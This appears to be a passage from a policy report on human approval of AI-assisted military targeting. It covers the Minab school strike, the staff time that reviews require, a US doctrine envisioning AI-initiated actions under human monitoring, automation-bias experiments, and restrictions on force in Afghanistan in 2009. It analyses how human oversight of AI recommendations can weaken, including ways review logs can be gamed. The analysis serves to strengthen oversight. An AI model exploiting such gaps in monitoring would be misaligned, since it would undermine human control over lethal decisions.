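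Officials also cite haste as a cause, because the order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets. They have seen evidence that the public hasn't, so their view deserves weight. But no published record shows how long anyone spent on the Minab file, and the wrong label had already gone uncorrected for about nine years without that time pressure.

Whether a longer review would have saved the school depends on what information the reviewer had. A reviewer with 30 minutes but only the main database would have seen the same wrong label, while one with a recent satellite picture or the school's website might have noticed the mistake in one minute. Civilian-harm specialists, whose checks include mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, never looked at the site, and it is unclear whether they would have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments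 at a Pentagon centre, told the Associated Press that the lists of protected sites these specialists use were known to be out of date, and that staff cuts had stopped updates.

A reviewer who recognised the school could have taken that one building off the target list and left the rest of the attack as planned. The Associated Press counts at least five buildings hit in the compound, and Just Security notes that those belonging to the Revolutionary Guard's navy were a lawful target. A log that recorded only whether somebody approved the attack on "the compound" would leave out the decision to include the school.

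Article 57 already required attackers to verify the target, so the burden of doing so would not count against a new rule. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and the UN mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

### What a review time costs

The staff time that reviews require is simple to calculate:

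person-hours = number of nominations × minutes per review / 60

Approving 1,000 nominations at 20 seconds each takes about 5.6 person-hours, so one person could do it in a day. At 30 minutes each, it takes 500 person-hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts.

A hypothetical headquarters has ten reviewers, who together can work 80 hours a day. Its software nominates 1,000 targets a day, and a new rule requires "adequate review", which lawyers take to mean about 30 minutes per target. The headquarters could respond in several ways.

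| Response | Reviewers | Nominations reviewed per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add staff | 63 | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| Attack less | 10 | 160 | 30 minutes |
| Review less deeply | 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 minutes |
| Sort by risk | 10 | 1,000 | 30 minutes for 100 near civilians, 2 minutes for the other 900 |

Adding 53 reviewers maintains the tempo, but if the headquarters reassigns the analysts who update the database, it will spend more time checking information that is more out of date.

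Attacking less removes 84% of the nominations, but not necessarily 84% of the military benefit. If the nominations are ranked well, the 160 that people review first will include many of the most valuable. To estimate how much benefit is lost, an assessor would have to find out what the other 840 were.

Sorting targets by risk relies on knowing which ones are near civilians. The database listed the Minab school as a military facility. Software that sorted by that label alone might have assigned it a two-minute review, though sorting by distance from schools on a public map would have assigned it a longer one.

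If the rule sets a strict minimum of 30 minutes per review, a shorter review is a breach, but the headquarters can hide it. A reviewer might open six files at once, leave them open for half an hour and spend five minutes on each, and the log will record six 30-minute reviews.

A force that chooses the day of its attack can also start reviewing targets earlier. Ten reviewers could examine 1,000 sites in 6.25 working days, leaving only a last check for changes. The one reviewer left on Centcom's civilian-harm team would need 62.5 working days. Starting early wouldn't help with targets that appear suddenly, and a review done months in advance goes out of date.

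All these headquarters could report that they follow the rule, but one adds staff to do so, another leaves targets unstruck, and another makes mistakes that it may never discover. An assessor who records only compliance would judge the same rule harmless in one place and crippling in another without knowing why, so assessors also have to record which response each force chose.

### The revised American doctrine

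The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances may require completely autonomous systems.

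The same document also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, says that automation doesn't replace human thinking, and holds commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they use. It includes new material on limiting civilian harm, and predicts that AI will help find errors by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts hope for more automation for this reason, such as an automatic comparison with public maps that would flag a possible school for a person to examine. After Minab, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many.

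A Pentagon official, asked about the new doctrine, said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply describes present practice, while the disputed chapter is about the future, so it can be accurate without ruling out any future practice. It also does not specify which decisions count as critical. If approving a strike is critical but ranking the nominated targets is not, software could determine which 160 of 1,000 nominations a person sees.

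Directive 3000.09 would not clearly prevent the change, because it requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgment. Annett and Giordano overstate this standard when they write that the directive mandates human involvement in every operational engagement of AI-based systems.

Moving from approval to monitoring would also remove much of the evidence of human review. If an officer has to approve each action, the log has a name and time for every approval, but under monitoring it has them only for interventions. If a night's log lists 300 actions and no interventions, the officer may have watched all 300 and agreed, or may have been looking at another screen. To know which happened, a force would have to record what the officer had open or occasionally ask for confirmation, and asking would bring back some of the delay that monitoring was meant to avoid.

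### The records an assessor would need

Approval logs would answer many of the questions that the reporting on Gaza and Iran leaves open. For each nomination, including those that people refused, an assessor would want:

- the time each reviewer spent, and how many other files they had open
- what the reviewer saw, including the age of the newest picture and any warnings
- the decision, and the reason for it in a few words
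- any later finding that the nomination or the refusal was wrong.

Review time is the easiest of these to collect, and probably the least informative on its own. An average also hides the cases that matter. If reviewers spend 10 seconds on each of 900 nominations and 60 minutes on each of the other 100, the average is a little over six minutes, but every review is much shorter or much longer than that.

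The rejection rate is more useful when an assessor also knows how many nominations were wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewers reject 20. They caught at most 20 of the 100 errors, and only 10 if half of the rejected nominations were valid targets. A low rejection rate alone doesn't prove that the review was careless, because reviewers have little to reject when most nominations are correct. Controlled experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's errors.

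Written reasons help to separate the two kinds of rejection, because another person can check a reason such as "newest picture four years old" but not "not satisfied." Reasons for approval deserve the same attention. A reviewer who had to write down the evidence that the Minab building was still military would at least have had to look for it.

Later findings of error are the hardest to get. An attack that kills more than a hundred children becomes known even if the attacker says nothing, but nobody may ever investigate the death of one man whom a system wrongly marked as a fighter. Dividing known errors by the number of attacks therefore doesn't give a reliable error rate. It would be better for people outside the chain of command to examine a random sample of strikes and refusals. They would need evidence the reviewers didn't have. Annett and Giordano warn that a force may judge its results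 with the same data systems that produced the decision. Anyone who assessed the Minab strike from the old database would have recorded a hit on a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Official inquiries can be slow even for the worst cases. In 2021 the Pentagon admitted within a month that it had killed ten civilians in a drone strike in Kabul, but its report on Minab was still unpublished on 23 October 2026, almost eight months after the strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military delayed its review of the intelligence.

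Full logs would reveal sources and methods, so no force will publish them during a war. A parliamentary committee or an inspector general could read them in secret and release the number of targets nominated and rejected, the distribution of review times, and the number of errors found in the sample. These figures would show whether a typical approval took 20 seconds or 30 minutes without identifying any target.

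## Experiments on human approval of AI recommendations

A rule that requires human approval improves attacks only if the reviewer changes some decisions for the better. Researchers can rarely tell from wartime logs whether this happens, because often nobody finds out which recommendations were wrong. In an experiment, the researcher decides which recommendations are wrong and can count how many of those the participants reject. However, few of these experiments involve soldiers, and the participants know that nobody will die.

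### The reviewer's two error rates

A reviewer can approve a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 of them right. A careful reviewer rejects 50% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A deferential reviewer rejects 10% and 1%, respectively. The table also includes an inattentive reviewer who rejects 5% of all recommendations at random.

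| Reviewer | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share wrong | Right ones lost per wrong one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% | – |
| Deferential | 891 | 90 | 9.2% | 0.9 |
| Careful | 855 | 50 | 5.5% | 0.9 |
| Random | 855 | 95 | 10% | 9 |

The careful and random reviewers both reject 45 right recommendations, but the careful one stops 50 wrong ones and the random one only 5.

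The careful and deferential reviewers both give up 0.9 correct attacks for each mistaken attack they prevent. A commander who finds that tradeoff acceptable should want the careful reviewer, and one who doesn't should want no review. The deferential reviewer makes sense only if careful review takes much more time.

The number of right recommendations rejected for each mistake prevented also depends on the system's accuracy. If 990 of the 1,000 recommendations are right, the careful reviewer stops 5 of the 10 wrong ones and rejects about 50 right ones, or ten for each mistake prevented. The share of mistakes still halves, from 1% to about 0.5%. As systems become more accurate, a force therefore gives up more lawful attacks per mistake prevented, unless its reviewers also get better at recognising right recommendations.

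### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the recommendation was right.

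The probability that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. People were also about three percentage points more likely to change their answer in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft, so the difference can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice is meant to correct errors. The participants also averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The results are therefore much better evidence of who takes advice from a machine than of how well people review it.

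*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who did the same task, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores.

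The cadets probably stopped fewer than 92% of the AI's errors, because an error also goes through when a participant has already misidentified the aircraft and the AI gives the same wrong answer. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the easier timed rounds, the cadets stopped roughly 69% of the AI's errors (77 minus 8) and the civilians 34% (52 minus 18). Both estimates are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. On these estimates, the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft would account for 25 points of the 35-point gap between the groups, and their greater resistance to bad advice for only 10. An army may therefore improve its reviewers most by making them better at the task itself.

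The other error rate, the share of correct recommendations that people reject, is harder to determine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%, and conclude that the two groups were about equally averse to algorithms. But the cadet count probably includes cadets who already had the right answer and kept it. The figure is based on 516 trials, which seem to include every easier round with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds. If 44% of these trials were rejections of correct advice, the cadets rejected more than 80% of the correct advice they received, which is implausible for people who usually knew the answer.

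The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools spread widely in between. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Still, the difference between 8% and 18% is large, and this is one of the few experiments to measure automation bias in future officers.

### Recommendations to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies in a simulation and then received feedback from a robot. The feedback was random, but participants relied on it enough to reduce their accuracy by about 20% in both experiments. People might be more careful if they believed that a life depended on their decision.

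Participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to spare someone. This is encouraging for a rule requiring human approval of strikes, because the AI's most serious mistakes would be recommendations to attack civilians.

But the participants had made their own identification before the robot gave its opinion. An officer who receives a name that software has already marked, as in the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza, may have no earlier judgement to defend. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, half of the participants looked at scanning results and picked the likely terrorist from a group of people. Practically none chose the person labelled C. The other half saw the same results and then learned that an AI had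 identified C as the terrorist. In this group, 35% chose C, more than chose anyone else. Everyone who chose C said they had trusted the AI.

The different tasks make it impossible to tell how much the order mattered. A researcher could find out by giving one group of officers the file before the recommendation and another group both at once. The result would be useful to anyone drafting a rule, because the order is easy to prescribe.

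### Less time and less sleep

A minimum decision time is worth having only if people review AI recommendations better when they have more time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants judged whether two faces belonged to the same person, saw a facial-recognition system's decision and could then revise their own. They changed 14.8% of their decisions under low time pressure, 17.0% under medium pressure and 17.7% under high pressure. The difference between medium and high pressure was small enough to be due to chance.

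Accuracy rose along with reliance on the system, so deferring to a machine under time pressure can be sensible if the machine is better than a hurried person. Relieving the pressure had a modest effect, with people changing about three fewer decisions in every hundred. Extra time could matter more in air defence because an operator can use it to get new information, whereas someone comparing two faces has everything on the screen from the start.

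In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues used a task closer to war. Participants matched missiles to missions with the help of an automated planning aid. The researchers changed the time requirements towards the end, expecting participants to rely more on the aid to cope with the extra work. Participants therefore faced pressure after they had grown used to the automation, as would often happen in combat. A researcher could plant wrong recommendations before and after the change to measure how many more of them people approve under pressure.

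Fatigue seems to affect people's judgement of their own work. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which participants looked for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. The cues did not improve detection or classification when participants were alert, but detection with cues did not decline as they tired. Tired participants did, however, become more confident in their false alarms. This would weaken a procedure that sends only doubtful cases to another reviewer, because a tired officer may be sure of a mistaken identification and not send it on.

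### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI with military crews in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes DASH 2, a July 2025 experiment in which crews chose weapons for identified targets with and without software. The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

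Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need nearly 17 hours to check one company's output. In practice, a commander would see only the few options that the software ranked highest.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this enthusiastic account with a more measured one that a general gave days later. He described the errors in the AI's plans as subtle, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. The software might, for instance, choose the wrong sensor for the weather. To catch that error, a reviewer has to know the forecast and what the sensor can do in cloud, whereas anyone would notice a plan to send tanks on an air mission. The general expected people to keep checking plans for the foreseeable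 future.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025. The official account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, reports that AI tools produced complex plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

The officer in charge qualified this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under stress. Some participants were junior, and all worked with unclassified approximations of the data they normally use. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and texts so that its software could read them.

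The 97% and 48% figures also compare a machine's plans with plans people wrote themselves, so neither measures how well people review a machine's plans. A person who can't write a good plan in 19 minutes may still recognise a bad one. If the careful reviewer from the table checked 1,000 plans from the 97% tool, they would reject 15 of the 30 bad ones and about 49 of the 970 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens when a bad plan is carried out. A plan rated "viable and tactically valid" would probably work, but its target could still be unlawful.

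Later experiments have added little about review. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports an early trend towards faster decisions in a larger test in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on workload from the most recent DASH event. The published results from the series don't include the number of AI errors that crews caught, although the organisers could presumably count them. The experiments therefore help to estimate how much a review requirement would slow decisions, but not how many mistakes it would prevent.

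### Why combat may differ

Most participants in these experiments were not officers, but experience alone may not stop people from following bad advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong.

The error rates in these experiments probably make reviewers look better than they would be in practice. About half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, so it often contradicted what participants had just seen. A system that armies would buy should be wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and an officer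 reviews 50 a day, the officer will see an error about once every two days and could stop expecting errors in between.

Experimenters have a practical reason to use high error rates. Observing 100 wrong recommendations takes 10,000 reviews at a 1% error rate, but only 200 at 50%. A military force could get enough reviews at a low error rate by planting a few false files among the real ones in routine training, where officers already review large numbers of files.

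Fear could raise or lower the error rates. The cadets earned 0.1% of their course points for taking part and risked nothing by answering wrongly. Patriot crews in 2003 had to consider that an object on their screen might be a missile aimed at them. An operator in that position may approve a doubtful shot in self-defence, while a reviewer far from the front may fear an inquiry more than the enemy and be more reluctant to approve.

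The aircraft experiments also measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. They couldn't measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The Minab school strike may have involved such an error if staff relied on the software to flag outdated intelligence. A test of omission would need files that contain a visible problem, such as an old photograph with its date in the corner, but no warning.

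### Training and interfaces

If automation bias comes from habits that training or software can change, a poor result in one experiment is not an argument against human approval in general. The cadets' results are the best military evidence for this view. They switched to the adviser's answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% of the time when the adviser was still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to test results is a good habit, but it couldn't help in this experiment because the well-tested advisers were wrong as often as those still in testing.

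It is much less clear which part of the cadets' education made the difference. Being a cadet had a significant effect in the statistical model of who followed wrong advice, but knowledge of AI and practice scores did not. West Point may teach something that these measures miss, or it may attract people who are harder to sway. The nine-country results are also a reason for caution about short courses, because people with a moderate background in AI followed its advice more often than those with almost none. A one-day introduction might therefore increase deference, although those results compare different people and don't follow anyone through a course.

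Warning reviewers about AI error takes fewer resources than giving them a training course. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, participants classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that was wrong about one kind of sample. They then classified more samples without it, and the researchers checked whether they kept making the AI's mistake. According to the title, warning participants about AI error reduced the bias they acquired. Reviewers can thus adopt a system's mistakes, and switching the system off may not restore their judgement. Warnings may also be less effective for people in a hurry, as the alerts reportedly ignored before the Minab strike suggest.

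Training can't fully make up for a poor display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It finds risks in both philosophies and recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand their systems. Kahn and colleagues cite another review, which favours designs that make users check the machine's output independently and found that some explanations of that output can increase misplaced trust.

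Adding a second reviewer is a common suggestion. If two careful reviewers made their errors independently and both had to approve, they would stop 75% of the wrong recommendations and reject almost 10% of the right ones. If both relied on the same outdated source, the second reviewer would mostly add delay. Giving the second reviewer a different source would probably help more.

### Measuring control itself

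A reviewer may have a low error rate without having much control, for instance because the system is rarely wrong. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure control more directly in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They put 24 drivers in a simulator, where each overtook slower traffic in a car that partly steered itself. In every automated run, the software failed to detect a motorcycle and gave no warning, so the car would hit it unless the driver intervened. In one mode, the driver and the software turned the wheel together. In the other, the driver took over completely by applying a small force to the wheel.

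The researchers recorded the steering forces and, after each run, asked the drivers to rate from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, and whether they felt responsible. The more the driver and the software pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood them. In their comments, drivers also complained about the car resisting their steering.

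Researchers can use officers' ratings of their control and logs of their actions to check each other. Suppose an officer rates their control over a targeting system at 9 out of 10, but the log shows that they never opened the satellite picture and approved every planted error. That officer feels in control but exercises little. Another officer might catch most of the errors but give a rating of 3, perhaps because the system is hard to stop or its reasons are obscure, which error rates alone would not reveal.

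Experimenters need to ask operators about more than whether they feel in control. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly from the US Army's research laboratory, list several conditions for meaningful control, including that operators understand how the system works, can monitor its reliability, and have room for legal judgement. They also report that Army commanders currently check understanding by having subordinates explain the mission and their plan back to them. An experimenter could adapt this by asking an operator, before release, what the weapon will do if a bus turns onto the road. The simulator would then put a bus on the road, and the experimenter could compare the operator's answer with what the weapon did.

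Some of the driving method doesn't carry over to weapons. A driver feels the wheel move, sees the motorcycle and learns within seconds whether the intervention worked, while someone reviewing a target works from a file and may never learn whether the file was right. Nobody was trying to deceive the drivers, whereas an enemy can use decoys or hide among civilians. The researchers warned the drivers that the automation might fail, and it failed in every run, so the experiment can't show how people cope with long periods without a failure. George and colleagues treat their results from 24 people at one university as preliminary evidence for the method, not as findings about drivers in general.

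A military version of the experiment would have to make errors rare, perhaps by planting one in every hundred files over several weeks of ordinary shifts. Officers should rate their sense of control before the experimenters reveal which files were wrong, because people who have just learned that they approved a strike on a school will probably remember having had less control.

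## Tighter rules on force in Afghanistan

In July 2009 the commander of NATO's forces in Afghanistan limited air strikes and other uses of force so that his troops would kill fewer civilians. These limits are among the few restrictions on attacks whose effects researchers tried to measure during a war, using real incidents instead of planted errors. They were not a human-control requirement, because people decided on every attack both before and after the change.

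### The directive and its revision

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in June 2009. The month before, American aircraft had bombed the village of Garani in Farah province during a long firefight, killing at least 26 civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reports that US Central Command judged the strikes lawful but advised that troops facing no direct or imminent threat should put avoiding civilian casualties first.

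McChrystal's tactical directive of 1 July followed that advice. It told commanders to limit close air support (air strikes in aid of ground troops) against residential compounds. If Taliban fighters take cover in a compound, for example, troops can break contact and wait them out instead of calling in aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*. Afghan forces would carry out any search of a home. According to Defense Update, commanders could still protect the lives of troops in direct combat. The directive went further than the legal duty to take precautions in attack, because it discouraged some strikes that the law allowed.

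Much of this repeated earlier directives. NATO (2009) had publicised one by McChrystal's predecessor that January, and ISAF had issued others in 2007 and 2008. An interviewee in Afghanistan told researchers that the versions were "practically the same". McChrystal, however, raised the subject constantly, in daily briefings and on visits to units. The change was even smaller for British air crews. In AIN's *ISAF adopts UK air rules* (2009), Royal Air Force commanders describe the new rules as catching up with procedures they had long followed. A study of what changed after July 2009 therefore mostly measures the effect of a commander insisting on a rule, rather than the effect of the rule's wording.

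General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal, issued a revised directive in August 2010. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* reports that he clarified the rules without rewriting them, because some troops had reportedly avoided calling in aircraft even when it was appropriate. Maher, writing for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, notes that Petraeus emphasised soldiers' right to self-defence. Subordinate commanders now needed his approval to add their own restrictions. Garamone (2010), in *Tactical Directive Stresses Coalition, Afghan Partnership*, adds that every patrol and operation had to include Afghan forces. The full text is classified, as Small Wars Journal's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010) notes, so only the parts that ISAF released are public.

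### Before and after July 2009

The main evidence on civilian deaths comes from the Joint Civilian Casualty Study by Sarah Sewall of Harvard, the analyst Larry Lewis and a small team. A heavily censored version is public as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010). The team visited Afghanistan in February and April 2010 to interview troops and officials. It also analysed ISAF's database of civilians its forces had killed or wounded between January 2009 and June 2010.

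Total casualties stayed roughly level over those eighteen months. Casualties from air strikes fell, while those from direct fire and "escalation of force" rose. In an escalation-of-force incident, soldiers at a checkpoint or in a convoy typically signal to an approaching driver, get no response and shoot.

Insurgents fight less in winter, so the team compared the first half of 2010 with the first half of 2009. Air strikes caused about 50% fewer civilian casualties in the later period. The decrease was 73% for aeroplanes supporting ground troops and 30% for helicopters.

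A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed that could have affected the result. In Afghanistan the coalition sent many more troops and fought more often, which should have increased casualties from air strikes, so the decrease is more impressive. The team also divided all the civilian casualties that ISAF caused by the number of troops and by the number of recorded combat incidents, and both rates fell. But these rates can fall without anyone becoming more careful if the extra troops mostly guard bases or fight brief clashes in unpopulated areas.

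The directive's timing also makes its effect harder to judge. McChrystal issued it weeks after an exceptionally deadly strike, and casualties usually fall after such an event whatever anyone does. The censored report leaves out the real totals, but suppose air strikes caused 120 casualties in the first half of 2009, including the 26 deaths at Garani, and 60 in the first half of 2010. Casualties would have fallen by 50%, or by 36% excluding Garani. However, the first half of 2010 also included a very deadly attack, in which helicopters killed 23 civilians and wounded 12 in Uruzgan province. The number of air incidents that harmed civilians also fell by about half, and a single deadly strike hardly affects that number.

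The decline may still have begun before July, since the team had only six months of earlier data. Extending the comparison further back would be difficult because ISAF set up its casualty-tracking cell only in late 2008, and the United Nations mission, UNAMA, started its electronic database in January 2009. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2017) covers ISAF-caused casualties from 2010 to 2013, so it has no baseline from before the directive.

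The best evidence that the restrictions worked is that casualties fell in the kind of attack the directive restricted most, air strikes on or next to compounds, and rose in checkpoint shootings, which it hardly addressed. A general lull in the war would probably have reduced both. Between 2007 and mid-2009, most American air strikes that harmed civilians hit a compound or something next to one. These strikes killed an average of ten civilians each, compared with one when no compound was involved. After mid-2009, the strikes that harmed civilians mostly targeted individuals and vehicles. The restrictions and McChrystal's insistence on them therefore seem likely to have reduced civilian deaths from air strikes. The claim that they reduced the harm ISAF caused overall is weaker because it depends on the adjustments for troops and combat.

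Some of the increase on the ground may have been a side effect of the tighter rules. A separate order told ground troops to stop firing warning shots, and the southern command believed this had increased civilian casualties by removing a step before lethal fire. Marines in the south said they now used aircraft as a last resort and had gone back to manoeuvre and small arms, which could reduce the risk to civilians from bombs but increase the risk from gunfire. An assessor who counted only air strikes would miss both effects. But a count of all civilian deaths in the war would have hidden the improvement because, as ISAF (2010) and the United Nations agreed, insurgents were killing more civilians.

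### Comparing patrols and districts

Researchers can't use national totals to separate the effect of a rule from the effects of everything else that happened in the same months. The political scientist Nils Weidmann told Science that researchers need variation in both space and time to study how civilian casualties and an insurgency affect each other.

Sewall and Lewis's team made one such comparison, between patrols with and without Afghan partners. Of the incidents in which coalition forces harmed civilians over four months from February 2010, 25 are labelled in the database as partnered, meaning Afghan forces were present, and 53 as independent. About 58% of all operations had Afghan partners, so an independent operation was about three times as likely to harm civilians as a partnered one.

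The team cautioned that this doesn't prove that partners prevented harm. Units may have taken Afghan soldiers along on easier operations. The database did not record how difficult an operation was, or distinguish a jointly planned raid from a convoy with a few Afghans in the last vehicle. The 58% figure came from three weeks in January, before the incidents. Lewis's report for the research centre CNA (2018) describes a case from that February in which American snipers shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. Afghan police posted with the snipers realised that he was a local farmer, but by then he was dead. A partner who knows the area can prevent a mistake like this only if someone consults them before firing.

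*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) tested McChrystal's reason for the directive, that killing civilians strengthens the insurgency. It combined ISAF's casualty records with ISAF's reports of violent incidents and compared districts that had similar earlier trends in violence. A typical ISAF-caused incident, with two civilian casualties, led to more violence in the same district over the next six months. The size of the effect is unclear because the abstract of this working paper gives one additional violent incident in the first six weeks and the introduction gives six.

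The researchers attribute the increase to revenge, because it built up slowly and appeared only where the casualties had occurred. This is the pattern they would expect if relatives and neighbours joined the insurgents. If propaganda had been the cause, casualties should have had a similar effect elsewhere in the country. The researchers found no comparable long-run increase in Iraq, so the result may not apply to other wars.

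Matching accounts for districts that were already violent or getting worse, but it can't rule out another cause of violence that arrives at the same time as the casualties. For example, a battalion that moves into a new valley may kill civilians in its first week and keep fighting there for months, and the fighting might have continued even if no civilian had died. A stricter test would compare strikes that killed civilians with similar strikes that missed them by luck.

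The paper also doesn't measure the directive's effect. To estimate it, an assessor would have to multiply the number of incidents the directive prevented by the number of violent incidents that follow each one. If it prevented 20 typical incidents, the coalition would have faced between 20 and 120 fewer violent incidents over the six-week periods that would have followed. Any such reduction would have made the troops safer, and an assessment should count it along with any harm the rules did to them.

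### Whether the rules cost soldiers' lives

Soldiers, bereaved families and some members of Congress argued that the restrictions endangered troops by delaying or denying air support. Some soldiers also complained that breaking contact let the enemy regroup and attack their comrades later.

Interviews by the U.S. Department of Defense team show how this could happen. Most soldiers and marines who named a specific worry feared that air support would come late. Some commanders had added restrictions to those in the directive. One Army brigade, for example, required a senior officer at a headquarters to clear every weapon dropped from an aircraft. In another case, a controller on the ground had dropped several 500-pound bombs on a compound without the desired effect and asked for a 2,000-pound one. An officer at headquarters made the extra human decision, though he had not followed the fight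 and knew less than the people he was overruling. He heard excited shouting about the bigger bomb, took it for aggression and ordered another 500-pound bomb.

Troops also blamed the directive for failures it had not caused. After a firefight at Ganjgal on 8 September 2009, soldiers believed they had not received air support because of the directive. A military investigation traced the failure to a communications breakdown at the unit's higher headquarters, and the directive specifically allowed force in such circumstances. However, the text alone can't settle every such dispute, because a nervous staff can refuse a strike that the rules permit.

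Comparing troop deaths before and after July 2009 wouldn't settle the matter either. In this invented example, soldiers in the south are three times as likely to die as those elsewhere, and the risk in each region stays the same. The coalition then sends 40,000 more troops to the south.

| Region | Troops before | Deaths before | Troops after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 20,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 180 |
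| Elsewhere | 40,000 | 40 | 40,000 | 40 |
| Total | 60,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 220 |

Deaths more than double, and even the death rate rises, from 1.7 to 2.2 per 1,000 soldiers. A critic could blame new rules introduced in the same month, even though they had no effect. Conversely, if the new troops had gone to quiet areas, the overall rate would have fallen and could have hidden an increase in deaths caused by the rules.

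CNA's report states that the changes in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the mission or an apparent increase in friendly casualties. The Open Society Foundations' *The Enduring Toll of Civilian Harm* likewise says that no empirical evidence supports the claim that protecting civilians put American forces at great risk. Both statements may be true, but they don't show that the rules did no harm to the mission or friendly forces. A force that expects 200 deaths in half a year will often have 14 more or fewer by chance, so ten deaths caused by the rules would not be detectable in the total.

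The strongest evidence that tighter rules had no military downside comes from a special-operations task force that changed how it chose and approached its targets. Sewall and Lewis's team charted the civilian casualties the task force caused, its own losses per operation and how often it found the person it was looking for. They concluded that the task force had reduced civilian harm while staying effective, but the figures are blacked out in the public version. Even if the conclusion is right, it may not apply to an infantry platoon under sudden fire, which lacks some of the options open to an elite unit that plans its raids.

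Comparing British and American losses could test whether the July 2009 directive put troops at greater risk, but nobody seems to have done this. If British rules barely changed and American rules changed a lot, any added risk should appear as a larger increase in American losses within the same districts and seasons. The comparison would be imperfect because American units were also moving into new areas. Records of requests for air support would be more direct evidence. An analyst could measure the minutes from each request to the strike or refusal, before and after the directive, and count the soldiers killed or wounded during that time.

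### What carries over to human control

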